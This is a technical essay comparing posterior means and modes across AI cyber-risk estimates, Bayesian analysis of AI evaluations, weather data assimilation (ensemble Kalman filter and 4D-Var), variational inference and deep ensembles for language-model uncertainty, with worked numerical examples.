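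With October 2025 AI, expected damage rose in seven scenarios but surprisingly fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers. The fall may also reflect the experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline. That lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

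The PERT formula shows how large this effect can be. With a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, the mean is 13.5. If the limits change to 5 and 20, the mean falls by 20% to 10.8. If the same thing happened to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, the mean of their product would fall by almost half, although every best guess was unchanged. The two apparent reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful. Comparing means is only safe if the people or programs that supply the ranges treat uncertainty the same way in both cases.

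Murray and colleagues describe all their results as "illustrative at this time" and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also think the model may handle extreme events badly, because experts find it hard to judge the size and likelihood of rare catastrophes while estimating an average. A PERT distribution makes this worse because it gives no probability to values above b. The methodology paper concludes that the estimate of total risk is probably too low where the true distribution has a fat tail, and recommends modelling such tails separately.

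### Why the mode is harder to find

An appendix to the cyber paper summarises 100,000 draws from the simulated experts for small-company ransomware. It gives the mode and two quantiles of annual damage, but not the mean.

| AI available to attackers | 5% quantile | Mode | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1,749 million |
| Solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2,910 million |

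To find the mode, the analyst first has to estimate the density, because damage can take any value and practically every draw is different. The usual method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on each draw and adds the curves together. The mode is the value at which the combined curve is highest. This value depends on the width of the bells, since narrow bells leave many accidental peaks and wide ones blur the real shape.

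The first row of the table can show how much the width matters. A lognormal curve with the same two quantiles, $9 million and $1,749 million, is a rough stand-in for the real distribution. Its highest point is at about $9 million, its median is $124 million and its mean is about $452 million. Smoothing moves the highest point a long way:

| Width of each bell (standard deviation) | Estimated mode |
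|---|---|
| No smoothing, exact curve | $9 million |
| $10 million | $20 million |
| $50 million | $50 million |
| $159 million | $95 million |

The peak moves because damage can't be negative. A wide bell near zero extends well into negative values, where there are no draws, so the smoothed curve peaks at a higher value, with draws on both sides.

The last width in the table comes from Scott's rule, a common formula that Murray and colleagues used for their density plots. With 100,000 draws, a standard version of the rule sets the width to a tenth of the draws' standard deviation. This works well for data shaped roughly like a bell curve. But in a distribution with a long tail, a few huge values inflate the standard deviation, which makes the bells too wide for the lower end, where most of the draws are.

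If the published mode of $103 million also comes from Scott's rule applied to dollar amounts, it may largely result from the smoothing. The real distribution is a mixture of products of bounded curves, so its peak could be far from the stand-in's $9 million, and the published mode doesn't show where that peak is.

Smoothing the logarithms of the draws would avoid the problem at zero, but it would find the peak of a different density, that of the logarithms. For the stand-in, that peak corresponds to $124 million, the same as the median. The mean needs no smoothing, and with 100,000 draws from the stand-in its standard error is about $5 million. The mean depends heavily on the largest draws, but an analyst can measure the resulting sampling error and reduce it by drawing more.

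### Sampling from evaluation results

The same approach works when the distributions come from test results instead of expert opinion. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with a nested structure, such as several types of task, several tasks of each type and a few attempts at each task. Testing the most advanced systems is expensive, so there may be too few attempts to estimate each task's success rate separately.

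A hierarchical model handles this by treating the tasks as related. Each task has its own unknown success rate, and further unknown parameters describe how the rates vary within a group of tasks. Suppose an agent fails all three attempts at one task, and its results on similar tasks suggest a Beta(3, 2) prior, which has a mean of 60%. The posterior mean for the failed task is then 3/8, or about 38%, compared with a raw score of zero. In a full hierarchical model, the 3 and the 2 are also unknown, and the program estimates them together with the success rates.

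A computer can seldom draw directly from the posterior for all these unknowns. Analysts therefore usually use Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each draw takes a random step from the previous one. The steps follow rules that make the number of draws in each region proportional to its posterior probability. Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so 10,000 of them usually contain less information than 10,000 independent draws, which makes the standard error larger than s/√N.

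Each draw contains a value for every unknown, from the success rate on a single task to the average for a whole group. To summarise one unknown, the analyst takes its value from every draw and calculates the mean and a credible interval. Ignoring the other unknowns' values averages over their uncertainty. The *HiBayES* software works with logs from Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations, and presents the results in plots and tables.

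Simpler evaluations don't need sampling. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives exact formulas for the posterior mean and credible interval of a model's score, even when answers are graded on several levels instead of pass or fail. It recommends reporting both the mean and the interval, and claiming a difference between two models only if their intervals don't overlap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods but also reports means, because medians can hide what happens in the tails.

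The overlap rule is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose two models have mean scores of 70% and 60%, each with an independent bell-shaped posterior and a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Their 95% intervals overlap between about 64% and 66%, yet the probability that the first model is better is almost 99%. An analyst can estimate this probability from posterior draws by subtracting the second model's score from the first's in each draw and calculating how often the difference is positive.

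## Ensemble and variational methods in weather forecasting

A simulation like the cyber model averages over its draws, so it naturally produces a mean. Other methods search for the single most probable answer, which is the mode. The clearest account of this difference comes from weather forecasting, where researchers have used both kinds of method on the same problem for decades and have worked out which summary each is meant to estimate.

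Weather forecasters need to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, meaning the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a grid. They have an imperfect earlier forecast of that state and new observations, which are noisy and leave gaps. *Data assimilation* combines the two by Bayes' rule, with the forecast as the prior and the observations as the evidence.

Computing a full posterior over so many variables is practically impossible, so practical methods estimate parts of it. Vetra-Carvalho (2018), in *The Ensemble Kalman filter*, a training lecture at the University of Reading, explains that variational methods solve for the mode of the posterior, while Kalman-based methods solve for its mean and covariance. *EnJoi* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning alternative, similarly treats the main variational method as an approximate search for the mode and the output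 of an ensemble filter as a set of draws from the posterior.

### The ensemble Kalman filter

An ensemble, in this field, is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. The ensemble Kalman filter runs the full weather model on each of them up to the time of the next observation. It then measures how each variable in the ensemble varies with the observed quantity, and uses that relationship to correct every forecast. For one unknown x and one observation y with error variance R, the correction is

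new x = old x + K × (y − predicted y)

K = covariance of x and predicted y / (variance of predicted y + R)

The number K is the *Kalman gain*. If the forecasts agree closely or the observation is poor, K is small and the forecasts hardly move. The covariance lets an observation correct estimates of quantities that nobody observed. For example, if the forecasts with low pressure over one town also have strong winds over the next, then a low pressure reading in the first town raises the estimated wind in the second.

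A common version of the filter adds random noise to each forecast's predicted observation. Suppose the forecast and the observation both have an error variance of 1, so K = 0.5. Moving every forecast halfway towards the same observation would leave a variance of only 0.25 among them, and the noise adds the other 0.25 needed to reach the correct posterior variance of 0.5.

The filter's correction is linear, so doubling the gap between y and its prediction doubles the change in x. The exact posterior mean is often nonlinear in y, and the filter can then only approximate it. Hodyss, Bishop and Morzfeld (2016), in *To what extent is your data assimilation scheme designed to find the...*, call the filter's estimate the best linear unbiased estimate, which has the smallest average squared error of any estimate that is linear in the observation.

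### 4D-Var

The main variational method is 4D-Var. As *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains, the "4D" stands for three dimensions of space and one of time, and "Var" refers to the use of optimisation. (Variational inference, a machine-learning method with a similar name, fits a whole distribution instead of a single state.) In its simplest form, 4D-Var needs no ensemble. It looks for the starting state x that minimises a cost:

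J(x) = (x − b)² / 2B + (y − m(x))² / 2R

Here b is the value from the earlier forecast, B is the variance of its error, and m(x) is the observation that the weather model predicts if the atmosphere starts at x. The first term penalises states far from the forecast and the second penalises states that fit the observation badly.

The state x that minimises this cost is the posterior mode. If the forecast and observation errors are both normal, the prior density is proportional to exp(−(x − b)² / 2B) and the likelihood to exp(−(y − m(x))² / 2R). Their product is exp(−J(x)), so J is minus the logarithm of the posterior, apart from a constant, and is lowest where the posterior density is highest. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (Hammoud, 2026) proves this for many variables and many observation times, and adds that the mode can be far from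 the mean if the posterior is strongly skewed or has several peaks.

The function m represents hours of simulated weather, so no formula gives the minimum. 4D-Var starts from a guess, replaces m near that guess with a straight line, and finds the lowest point of the resulting cost function, which is a parabola. It uses that point as the next guess and repeats the procedure until the guesses stop changing. The slope of the line comes from a second program, a linearised copy of the weather model. Vetra-Carvalho lists the work of writing and updating this copy among the method's main disadvantages, but as of 2018 the UK's Met Office and the European weather centre ECMWF both used methods based on 4D-Var for the atmosphere.

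### When they agree

Suppose the model is linear, m(x) = s × x, and all errors are normal. Across a large ensemble, the covariance of x with the predicted observation is then sB, and the variance of the prediction is s²B. The ensemble estimate is

b + [sB / (s²B + R)] × (y − sb)

Setting the slope of J to zero gives the same formula. The posterior is normal in this case, so its mean and mode are equal. *Ensemble Variational Assimilation and Bayesian Estimation* (Jardak and Talagrand, 2014) therefore describes the minimum of the cost function in the linear case as the mean of the posterior.

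The agreement requires an infinitely large ensemble, linearity and normal errors. If the model is nonlinear, adding more forecasts is not enough. According to *A comparison of nonlinear extensions to the ensemble Kalman filter* (2021), researchers do not expect these filters to converge to the correct posterior for nonlinear, non-Gaussian systems.

### An example with one variable

Hodyss and colleagues illustrate the effect of nonlinearity with a one-variable "weather model". The prior for the starting state x is normal, with mean 1.5 and variance 1. The later state is 5 tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so small starting values grow and large ones level off just below 5. The task is to estimate the starting state from an observation of the later state, which gives 2.5 with an error variance of 1.

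The model run from 1.5 predicts a later state of 4.53, so the observation is evidence for a lower start. The ensemble method draws many starting states from the prior and runs the model on each. The later states have a mean of 3.70 and a variance of 3.49, and their covariance with the starting states is 1.56. The gain is therefore 1.56 / (3.49 + 1) = 0.347, and the estimate is

1.5 + 0.347 × (2.5 − 3.70) = 1.08

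4D-Var minimises the cost function (x − 1.5)²/2 + (2.5 − 5 tanh(x))²/2. The first straight-line approximation to 5 tanh(x), taken at x = 1.5, has a slope of 0.90 and moves the guess to 0.49. The next two steps give 0.60 and 0.62, where the method settles.

With only one variable, the exact posterior is also easy to calculate numerically, by evaluating exp(−J) at closely spaced points. The last column of the table shows each estimate's average squared error over this posterior.

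| Estimate of the starting state | Value | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4D-Var, first step only | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Posterior mode (4D-Var) | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Posterior median | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Posterior mean | 0.94 | 0.37 |
| Linear ensemble estimate | 1.08 | 0.39 |

The mean is higher than the mode because the curve levels off. Every starting state above 2 leads to a later state between 4.8 and 5, so the observation is about equally strong evidence against each of them. This leaves a long upper tail, with 14% of the probability above 1.5. The ensemble method overshoots the mean because it applies one gain to every possible observation. Its error is still much closer than the mode's to that of the exact mean.

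The first row matters in practice because some weather centres in 2016 stopped after one linearisation. They had found that the benefits of repeating it did not justify the extra computation. Hodyss and colleagues point out that such a scheme does not find the mode. In this example, its estimate is further from both the mean and the median than the mode is.

### Reading the uncertainty from the peak

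*Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) notes that variational methods are inherently limited because they don't automatically provide the covariance of the posterior. The usual remedy is to look at how sharply the cost function J curves at its minimum. The sharper the curve, the faster the density falls off on both sides of the mode. If the posterior is normal, its variance is exactly 1 divided by the second derivative of J. Using that number when the posterior isn't normal is called the *Laplace approximation*.

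In the example, the second derivative at the mode is 12.1, which implies a variance of 0.082. (4D-Var leaves out one term of the second derivative, which gives a variance of 0.076.) The true posterior variance is 0.366, more than four times as large. The approximation fails because it uses only the shape of the density at the peak, which doesn't reflect the long tail. A 95% interval based on the curvature runs from 0.06 to 1.18, but almost a quarter of the posterior lies above 1.18.

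Hodyss and colleagues print different figures, 0.0593 for the variance from the curvature and 0.240 for the true variance. Neither figure follows from the example as they state it. The 0.0593 comes from a model slope of 3.98, but the slope at 0.62 is 3.48. A slope of 3.98 belongs to a starting state of 0.49, which would be the mode if the observation were 2.0 instead of 2.5. This suggests that the 0.0593 is left over from an earlier version of the example. It doesn't explain the 0.240, because an observation of 2.0 gives a true variance of 0.224. Their conclusion that the variance from the curvature badly understates the uncertainty still holds with the corrected numbers.

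Another way to estimate the uncertainty is to build an ensemble of variational estimates. Jardak and Talagrand add random errors to the data, with the same distribution as the real errors, and minimise the cost function again for each altered data set. In the linear case with normal errors, the resulting estimates are independent draws from the posterior. This is not guaranteed in nonlinear cases, so they test whether events that the ensemble gives a certain probability happen about that often.

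### Which is the better estimate?

One argument for the mean is that it minimises expected squared error. The mean also suits ensembles, because forecasters who add perturbations to a central state want the ensemble's average to equal that state. Hodyss and colleagues cite the meteorologist Andrew Lorenc, who has argued for adjusting variational methods to produce something closer to the mean. He and Tim Payne argued that the most likely state is less useful when the method covers a longer period than the weather can be predicted for.

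The argument for the mode is that it is a state the model can pass through. Suppose forecasters are unsure of the position of a small, deep storm. Averaging the pressure maps for all its possible positions produces a wide, shallow depression that appears in none of them. The average can be the best estimate of the pressure at every point and still misrepresent the storm's size and depth.

The one-variable example has the same problem. The mean starting state is 0.94 and the posterior mean of the later state is 3.24, but running the model from 0.94 gives 3.68, so no single run passes through both means. Running the model from the mode, 0.62, gives 2.75, and this is the most probable run.

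But 2.75 is the mode of the later state only in that sense. The posterior density of the later state alone has two peaks, one at about 3.2 and a higher one at about 4.99. Only about 4% of the probability lies above 4.9, but the density is highest there because the model maps all the large starting values into a narrow strip below 5. So a forecaster who asks for "the most likely later state" could get 2.75 or 4.99, depending on whether the question is about whole runs or the later state alone. The mean of the later state is 3.24 either way.

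Realisability is also a weaker argument for the mode than it seems. Every draw from the exact posterior is a state that the model can pass through, so someone who needs a coherent scenario can take a few draws and see how much they differ. The mode is the most probable of these states, but it can be untypical when the distribution has a long tail. Hodyss and colleagues decline to take sides. The case for the mean is stronger when someone needs a single number close to the truth, but a set of draws is probably more useful than the mean or the mode when they need a scenario.

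In practice, both options are approximations, and the one that aims at the mean may be less accurate. *A comparison of nonlinear extensions to the ensemble Kalman filter* states that 4D-Var handles nonlinearity more accurately than basic ensemble filters because it works with the true posterior. Jardak and Talagrand compared their ensemble of variational estimates with two other methods on a standard test model, a ring of 40 variables that behaves chaotically like weather.

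| Method | Error after 5 days of observations | Error at the end of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of variational estimates | 0.22 | 1.49 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Particle filter | 0.76 | 2.62 |

The particle filter weights each forecast by how well it fits the observations, and doesn't assume that any distribution is normal. In principle it comes closest to Bayes' rule, but it needs a very large ensemble, and these experiments used 30 members. The result shows that a method built on minimising an objective function can have a lower error than one designed to estimate the mean. It comes from one toy model, so it doesn't settle which method is best for real weather.

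Many centres now combine the two approaches, for example by using an ensemble to estimate the forecast error in the 4D-Var cost function. Vetra-Carvalho considers neither method clearly better and says hybrids are meant to combine the strengths of both. However, a hybrid can produce an estimate that is neither the mode nor the mean, as Hodyss and colleagues found when they replaced the slope in 4D-Var with one estimated from an ensemble and repeated the steps until the guesses settled.

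### Why good observations make the choice matter less

The mean and the mode are far apart in the example partly because the observation is imprecise. If its error variance were 0.01 instead of 1, the mode would be 0.550 and the mean 0.551. The gap would fall from about half the posterior's standard deviation to 4% of it.

This happens even though the forecast of the later state is far from normal, with a tall, narrow peak just below 5. The observation adds (2.5 − later state)² / 2R to the cost function for the later state. This term is a parabola whatever the model, and a parabola in the cost function corresponds to a normal density. The smaller R is, the more this term outweighs the rest of the cost function. Many independent observations have the same effect as one accurate one. A nonlinear model can therefore produce a badly skewed forecast and still leave a nearly normal posterior once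 the observations are included.

This can fail if observations are far apart in time, because the forecasts spread out in between and the next batch may not be enough to pull them into one bell curve. More accurate observations also don't help when different starting states lead to the same observation. Hodyss and colleagues chose tanh because it gives each later state exactly one possible starting state. If the model squared the starting state, a later state of 4 could come from either 2 or −2, and a more accurate observation would sharpen both peaks without removing either.

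Measurements of the strongest AI models are closer to the poor observation. When a model passes nearly everything on a test, the result is like a later state near 5, because it rules out weak models but hardly distinguishes between strong ones. The choice of summary therefore matters more for these models than for well-observed weather.

### Fitted curves and simulations

Published AI estimates come from both kinds of method. The cyber model's simulation gives a mean, while fitting a curve by penalised maximum likelihood gives a mode.

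Penalised maximum likelihood finds the parameter θ that makes the following as large as possible:

log-likelihood of the data − θ² / 2v

The second part penalises extreme values. Like the penalty on steep slopes that METR used until March 2026, it is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, here with variance v. The maximum is therefore the posterior mode. The 4D-Var cost function is the same expression with the sign reversed and the forecast in place of zero.

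Suppose an AI agent fails all eight of its attempts at a task. A standard fit works with the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Without a penalty, the fit would push the log-odds towards minus infinity and the estimated chance of success towards zero. With v = 4, the fit gives log-odds of −2.48, or a 7.7% chance. Drawing log-odds from the same posterior and averaging the corresponding chances gives 8.8%.

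The mode of 7.7% is close to the mean of 8.8%, but a mode depends on the scale. The same posterior expressed as a density over the chance of success peaks at 1.3%. An analyst who reports "the most probable success rate" could therefore defend either 7.7% or 1.3% from the same data and prior. The mean chance is 8.8% on both scales.

A penalty has the most influence where data are scarce, which may be why removing METR's penalty changed the results for recent models more than those for earlier ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a Bayesian model to the same data instead. It estimates that horizons double about every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1, if growth is exponential. A Bayesian analysis like this keeps the whole posterior, so readers can calculate a mean, a median or a quantile from it. A penalised fit gives only the mode,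 and it is risky to infer the rest of the posterior from the curvature there.

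## Variational inference and ensembles of neural networks

The words "variational" and "ensemble" mean different things in machine learning and weather forecasting. The forecasters' variational method, 4D-Var, searches for a single state, the posterior mode. *Variational inference* in machine learning fits a whole distribution to the posterior, and users usually summarise that distribution by its mean. A forecaster's ensemble is a set of starting states for one weather model, whereas an ensemble of neural networks is a set of separately trained networks whose predictions the user averages. In forecasting, variational methods give the mode and ensembles give the mean, but both machine-learning methods aim at an average, although variational inference often averages over only one peak of the posterior.

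In both cases the unknowns are the network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and a posterior over the weights describes how plausible each setting is. A large language model has billions of weights, so nobody can compute this posterior exactly.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a family of simple distributions, such as the normal distributions. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate q and the posterior p, it is

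KL(q‖p) = average under q of [log q(θ) − log p(θ | y)]

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The difficulty is that p(θ | y) contains p(y), which is usually too expensive to calculate. But Bayes' rule says that log p(θ | y) = log p(θ, y) − log p(y), where p(θ, y) is the prior times the likelihood. Substituting this gives

KL(q‖p) = log p(y) − ELBO(q)

ELBO(q) = average under q of [log p(θ, y) − log q(θ)]

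A program can calculate every term in the ELBO. Since log p(y) is the same for every q, the q with the highest ELBO also has the lowest KL divergence. ELBO stands for "evidence lower bound". The evidence is p(y), and the ELBO can't exceed log p(y) because the KL divergence can't be negative.

Blei and colleagues also write the ELBO as the average log-likelihood under q minus the divergence from q to the prior. The ELBO is therefore highest when q explains the data well while staying close to the prior.

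The invented time-horizon posterior is small enough for us to check this. There p(y) was 0.5, so ln p(y) is −0.693. If q is the prior, the penalty is zero and the ELBO is the average log-likelihood, −0.800. The gap between the two is 0.107, which equals the divergence from the prior to the posterior. The gap closes only when q is the posterior.

According to Blei and colleagues, variational inference tends to be faster than Markov chain Monte Carlo and easier to use with large data sets. But Markov chain Monte Carlo approaches the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, while variational inference can only find the best member of the chosen family of distributions.

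### Two peaks and one normal distribution

The KL divergence isn't symmetric, and its direction matters a great deal if the posterior has more than one peak. Suppose 60% of the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 0 and 40% is one centred on 8, both with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior then has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 4.04. The table compares three possible normal approximations to this posterior.

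| Approximation q | KL(q‖p) | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.51 | 12.1 |
| Mean 8, standard deviation 1 | 0.92 | 18.5 |
| Mean 3.2, standard deviation 4.04 | 2.10 | 0.72 |

Variational inference minimises KL(q‖p), so it selects the first row. This divergence is an average under q, so it is large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. The wide distribution in the third row does this between the peaks, where its density at θ = 4 is over 700 times the posterior's. The narrow distribution in the first row misses 40% of the posterior but has a divergence of only −log 0.6, or 0.51.

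KL(p‖q) is an average under the posterior instead, so ignoring the peak at 8 is very costly. For a normal q with mean m and variance s², the part that depends on q is

½ log s² + [variance of p + (mean of p − m)²] / 2s²

Minimising KL(p‖q) would set m to the posterior mean and s² to the posterior variance, but it requires averages under the posterior, which the analyst couldn't calculate. Minimising KL(q‖p) instead uses averages under q, which are easy to estimate because q is simple enough to draw from. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) illustrates the difference on a two-peaked distribution, where minimising KL(p‖q) covers both peaks and minimising KL(q‖p) fits only one.

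Variational inference reports the mean of an approximation. In this example that mean is 0, the posterior mode, and the reported standard deviation is a quarter of the true one. The result may not be near the highest peak, because the second row is a local optimum and a program that starts near 8 will probably stay there.

When the posterior has a single peak, the error in the mean is usually smaller. In the one-variable weather example of Hodyss and colleagues, the posterior mode was 0.62 and the posterior mean was 0.94. The normal distribution that minimises KL(q‖p) has a mean of about 0.81. Its variance is about 0.12, only a third of the true 0.37 but better than the 0.08 estimated from the curvature at the mode.

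The approximation's spread can be too small even if the posterior is exactly normal. The most common family, *mean-field*, treats the unknowns as independent. If two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best mean-field approximation gets the means right but gives standard deviations of only 0.44. Blei and colleagues say that variational inference generally underestimates the posterior variance because of its objective, but that its predictions don't necessarily suffer. That is a fair defence if the user needs only predictions.

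### Deep ensembles

A simpler approach is to train the same network several times and average the predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommended five networks by default. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the whole training set in a different order. To classify an image, the user averages the five networks' probabilities for each label.

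Ordinary training searches for weights with a high likelihood, or a high posterior density if it includes a penalty on large weights. Each network in the ensemble therefore ends up roughly at a mode. If the networks reach different modes, their average prediction approximates the predictive mean over those modes.

We should average the networks' predictions, not their weights. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues consider a model that squares its unknown, like the weather model in which 2 and −2 both led to 4. Averaging the two predictions gives 4, but averaging 2 and −2 gives 0, which predicts 0. Neural networks have many symmetries of this kind. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output.

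The type of average matters too. If two networks assign probabilities of 90% and 1% to an event, the ordinary average is 45.5%, while averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives 23%. Only the ordinary average is the predictive probability. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues show that the ordinary average minimises the mean KL divergence from the individual predictions to the combined one, and that the logarithmic average minimises the mean divergence in the other direction.

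For a numerical quantity, each network predicts a mean and a variance, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summarise the ensemble by a normal distribution with the overall mean and variance. Suppose three of the five networks predict 0 and two predict 8, all with a standard deviation of 1. The ensemble then has the two-peaked distribution above, and its summary is the normal distribution in the third row of the table, which is not the one that variational inference gives. This summary does not show the gap between the peaks, but its mean and spread are right.

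Still, a deep ensemble only approximates Bayes' rule, because it counts every network equally, however much posterior probability surrounds its mode. If random starts led to the two peaks equally often, the ensemble's mean would be 4 instead of 3.2. The ensemble also doesn't capture how much the weights could vary around each mode. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative.

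They found that the ensemble was at least as well calibrated as approximate Bayesian networks and expressed more uncertainty about unfamiliar kinds of input. Giving each network a bootstrap sample of the data made the results worse. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and neural networks need a lot of data.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why random starts were enough. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and compared networks from different starts with variations on a single trained network. They measured how much the predictions within each group differed on unfamiliar pictures from another data set, SVHN.

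| Source of the networks | Disagreement on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one trained network | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution around one network, with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution around one network, with independent weights | 0.034 |

Networks trained from different starting points disagreed more than ten times as much as networks sampled from the independent normal distribution. This fits the explanation that variational methods explore one peak while ensembles explore several. But the evidence is indirect, because Fort and colleagues built their normal distributions from the last stages of training instead of fitting them by maximising the ELBO. They also found that combining the approaches, by sampling around each member of an ensemble, worked better than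 either alone.

### Results for large language models

Few groups can afford to train a large language model several times from scratch, so most recent comparisons use fine-tuning. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Researchers can then approximate a posterior over the adapter's weights alone.

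*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares nine such methods on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, including text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The deep ensemble consists of ten adapters on the same base model. BLoB, one of the variational methods, learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in one of the adapter's two matrices. At every training step it draws weights from these normal distributions, estimates the ELBO, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to raise it. To answer a question, it draws ten sets of weights and averages the ten predictions. ScalaBL, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, learns a distribution over far fewer numbers.

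In *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's code for all nine methods alongside their own sampling method, RA-LMC. They used 500 multiple-choice science questions (OpenBookQA) and 355 yes-or-no questions about medical images (SLAKE), and repeated the training four times. *Calibration error* is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, measured over groups of answers with similar confidence. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. Lower is better for both.

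| Method | Accuracy, science | Calibration error, science | Log loss, science | Calibration error, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fit | 91.4% | 7.0% | 0.62 | 10.3% |
| Single fit with a penalty (posterior mode) | 91.5% | 6.9% | 0.58 | 9.9% |
| Single fit with temperature scaling | 91.4% | 3.1% | 0.29 | 3.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.6% | 5.8% | 0.46 | 8.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.3% | 6.6% | 0.55 | 9.8% |
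| Laplace approximation | 91.9% | 9.3% | 0.32 | 6.6% |
| BLoB (variational) | 90.8% | 2.8% | 0.30 | 2.1% |
| ScalaBL (variational) | 90.9% | 3.5% | 0.29 | 3.5% |
| RA-LMC (sampling) | 92.1% | 3.0% | 0.26 | 5.1% |

The variational methods are much better calibrated than the deep ensemble, the opposite of what early work on image classifiers would suggest. The ensemble is only slightly better than a single fit. Monte Carlo dropout switches off some of the adapter's weights at random for each prediction. Its inventors interpret it as a form of variational inference, but it hardly helps.

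*Temperature scaling*, which isn't Bayesian, divides the model's log-odds by one number, chosen on a separate set of questions. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 99% confidence into 91%. The method never changes which answer the model gives the highest probability, but it removes more than half of the single fit's calibration error. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that it is probably the more straightforward choice for anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.

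The accuracy figures are too close to rank the methods, since each has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on 500 questions. Calibration error doesn't show whether a method was overconfident or underconfident. The Laplace approximation must have been underconfident on some science questions, because its accuracy and calibration error add up to more than 100%. Another group needs to replicate RA-LMC's results, since Sahin and colleagues designed the method. They had less reason to favour one of the other methods over another.

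Other comparisons found similar results. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced ScalaBL, found that deep ensembles did best among the standard methods, though the improvement was minor. On two test sets where the ensemble answered about 53% of questions correctly, its calibration error was still 17% and 19%. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025), which introduced BayesLoRA, found that BLoB was better calibrated than BayesLoRA on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but less accurate on almost all tasks.

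The advantage of Bayesian methods also depends on how much training data there is. When Samplawski and colleagues increased the size of one training set, all the methods gave similar results. With heavy noise added to the medical images, the single fits still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while the predictions of BLoB, ScalaBL and the Laplace approximation became more uncertain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The clearest benefit came from using a model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next. Most of the Bayesian methods then had a lower log loss than the single fits, and ScalaBL did especially well. Samplawski and some of the same colleagues developed ScalaBL, so an independent test would be useful here too.

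Training one adapter usually takes 5 to 20 minutes, so an ensemble of ten is feasible but needs ten times the training and storage. BLoB and ScalaBL need only one training run. When answering questions, however, they and the ensemble all run the full model ten times, while a single fit runs it once. The Laplace approximation avoids these repeated runs but needs far more memory, especially for large models.

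### Errors that every network shares

Adapters on the same base model probably make poor ensembles because they have so much in common. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, tested this by training small language models that shared the early part of their training and then continued separately. If the models share a fraction f of their training, the proportion of the disagreement that disappears is about

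0.857 × f^0.445

Sharing half of the training removes 63% of the disagreement between fully independent models. At a branching point of 62.5%, about 30% of the disagreement remains according to the formula. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that, from that point, pairs of adapters disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as pairs of fully retrained models. Adapters would therefore keep roughly 8% to 15% of the disagreement between independent models. These were small models that predict text one byte at a time, so the exact figures may not apply to Qwen3, but the result would explain why the ensemble improved calibration so little.

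Even fully independent networks can share errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide a model's avoidable loss, the part that isn't due to the text being unpredictable, into two parts:

average avoidable loss of the members = disagreement + avoidable loss of the ensemble

Averaging the networks' predictions lowers the loss by the amount of their disagreement, which an analyst can measure by comparing the networks. This comparison doesn't reveal the rest of the loss. If ten networks all assign an answer a probability of 90% and the right figure is 10%, their agreement hides the error. Variational inference has the same limitation, because it considers only weights for the chosen network design.

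The error that models share, which their disagreement can't reveal, shrinks faster than the disagreement as models grow. In the families of public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, making a model ten times larger reduces disagreement by 24% to 37% and shared error by 42% to 53%. Ensembles should therefore reveal a growing share of the avoidable error, although the estimate depends on how unpredictable the text is, which nobody knows exactly. For larger models, disagreement also showed where avoidable error was high better than a single model's confidence did, which could help a system decide when to ask a person.

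### From a network's output to a risk

All of these methods measure a network's uncertainty about its own outputs, such as which answer is right or which word comes next, but estimating risk requires more information.

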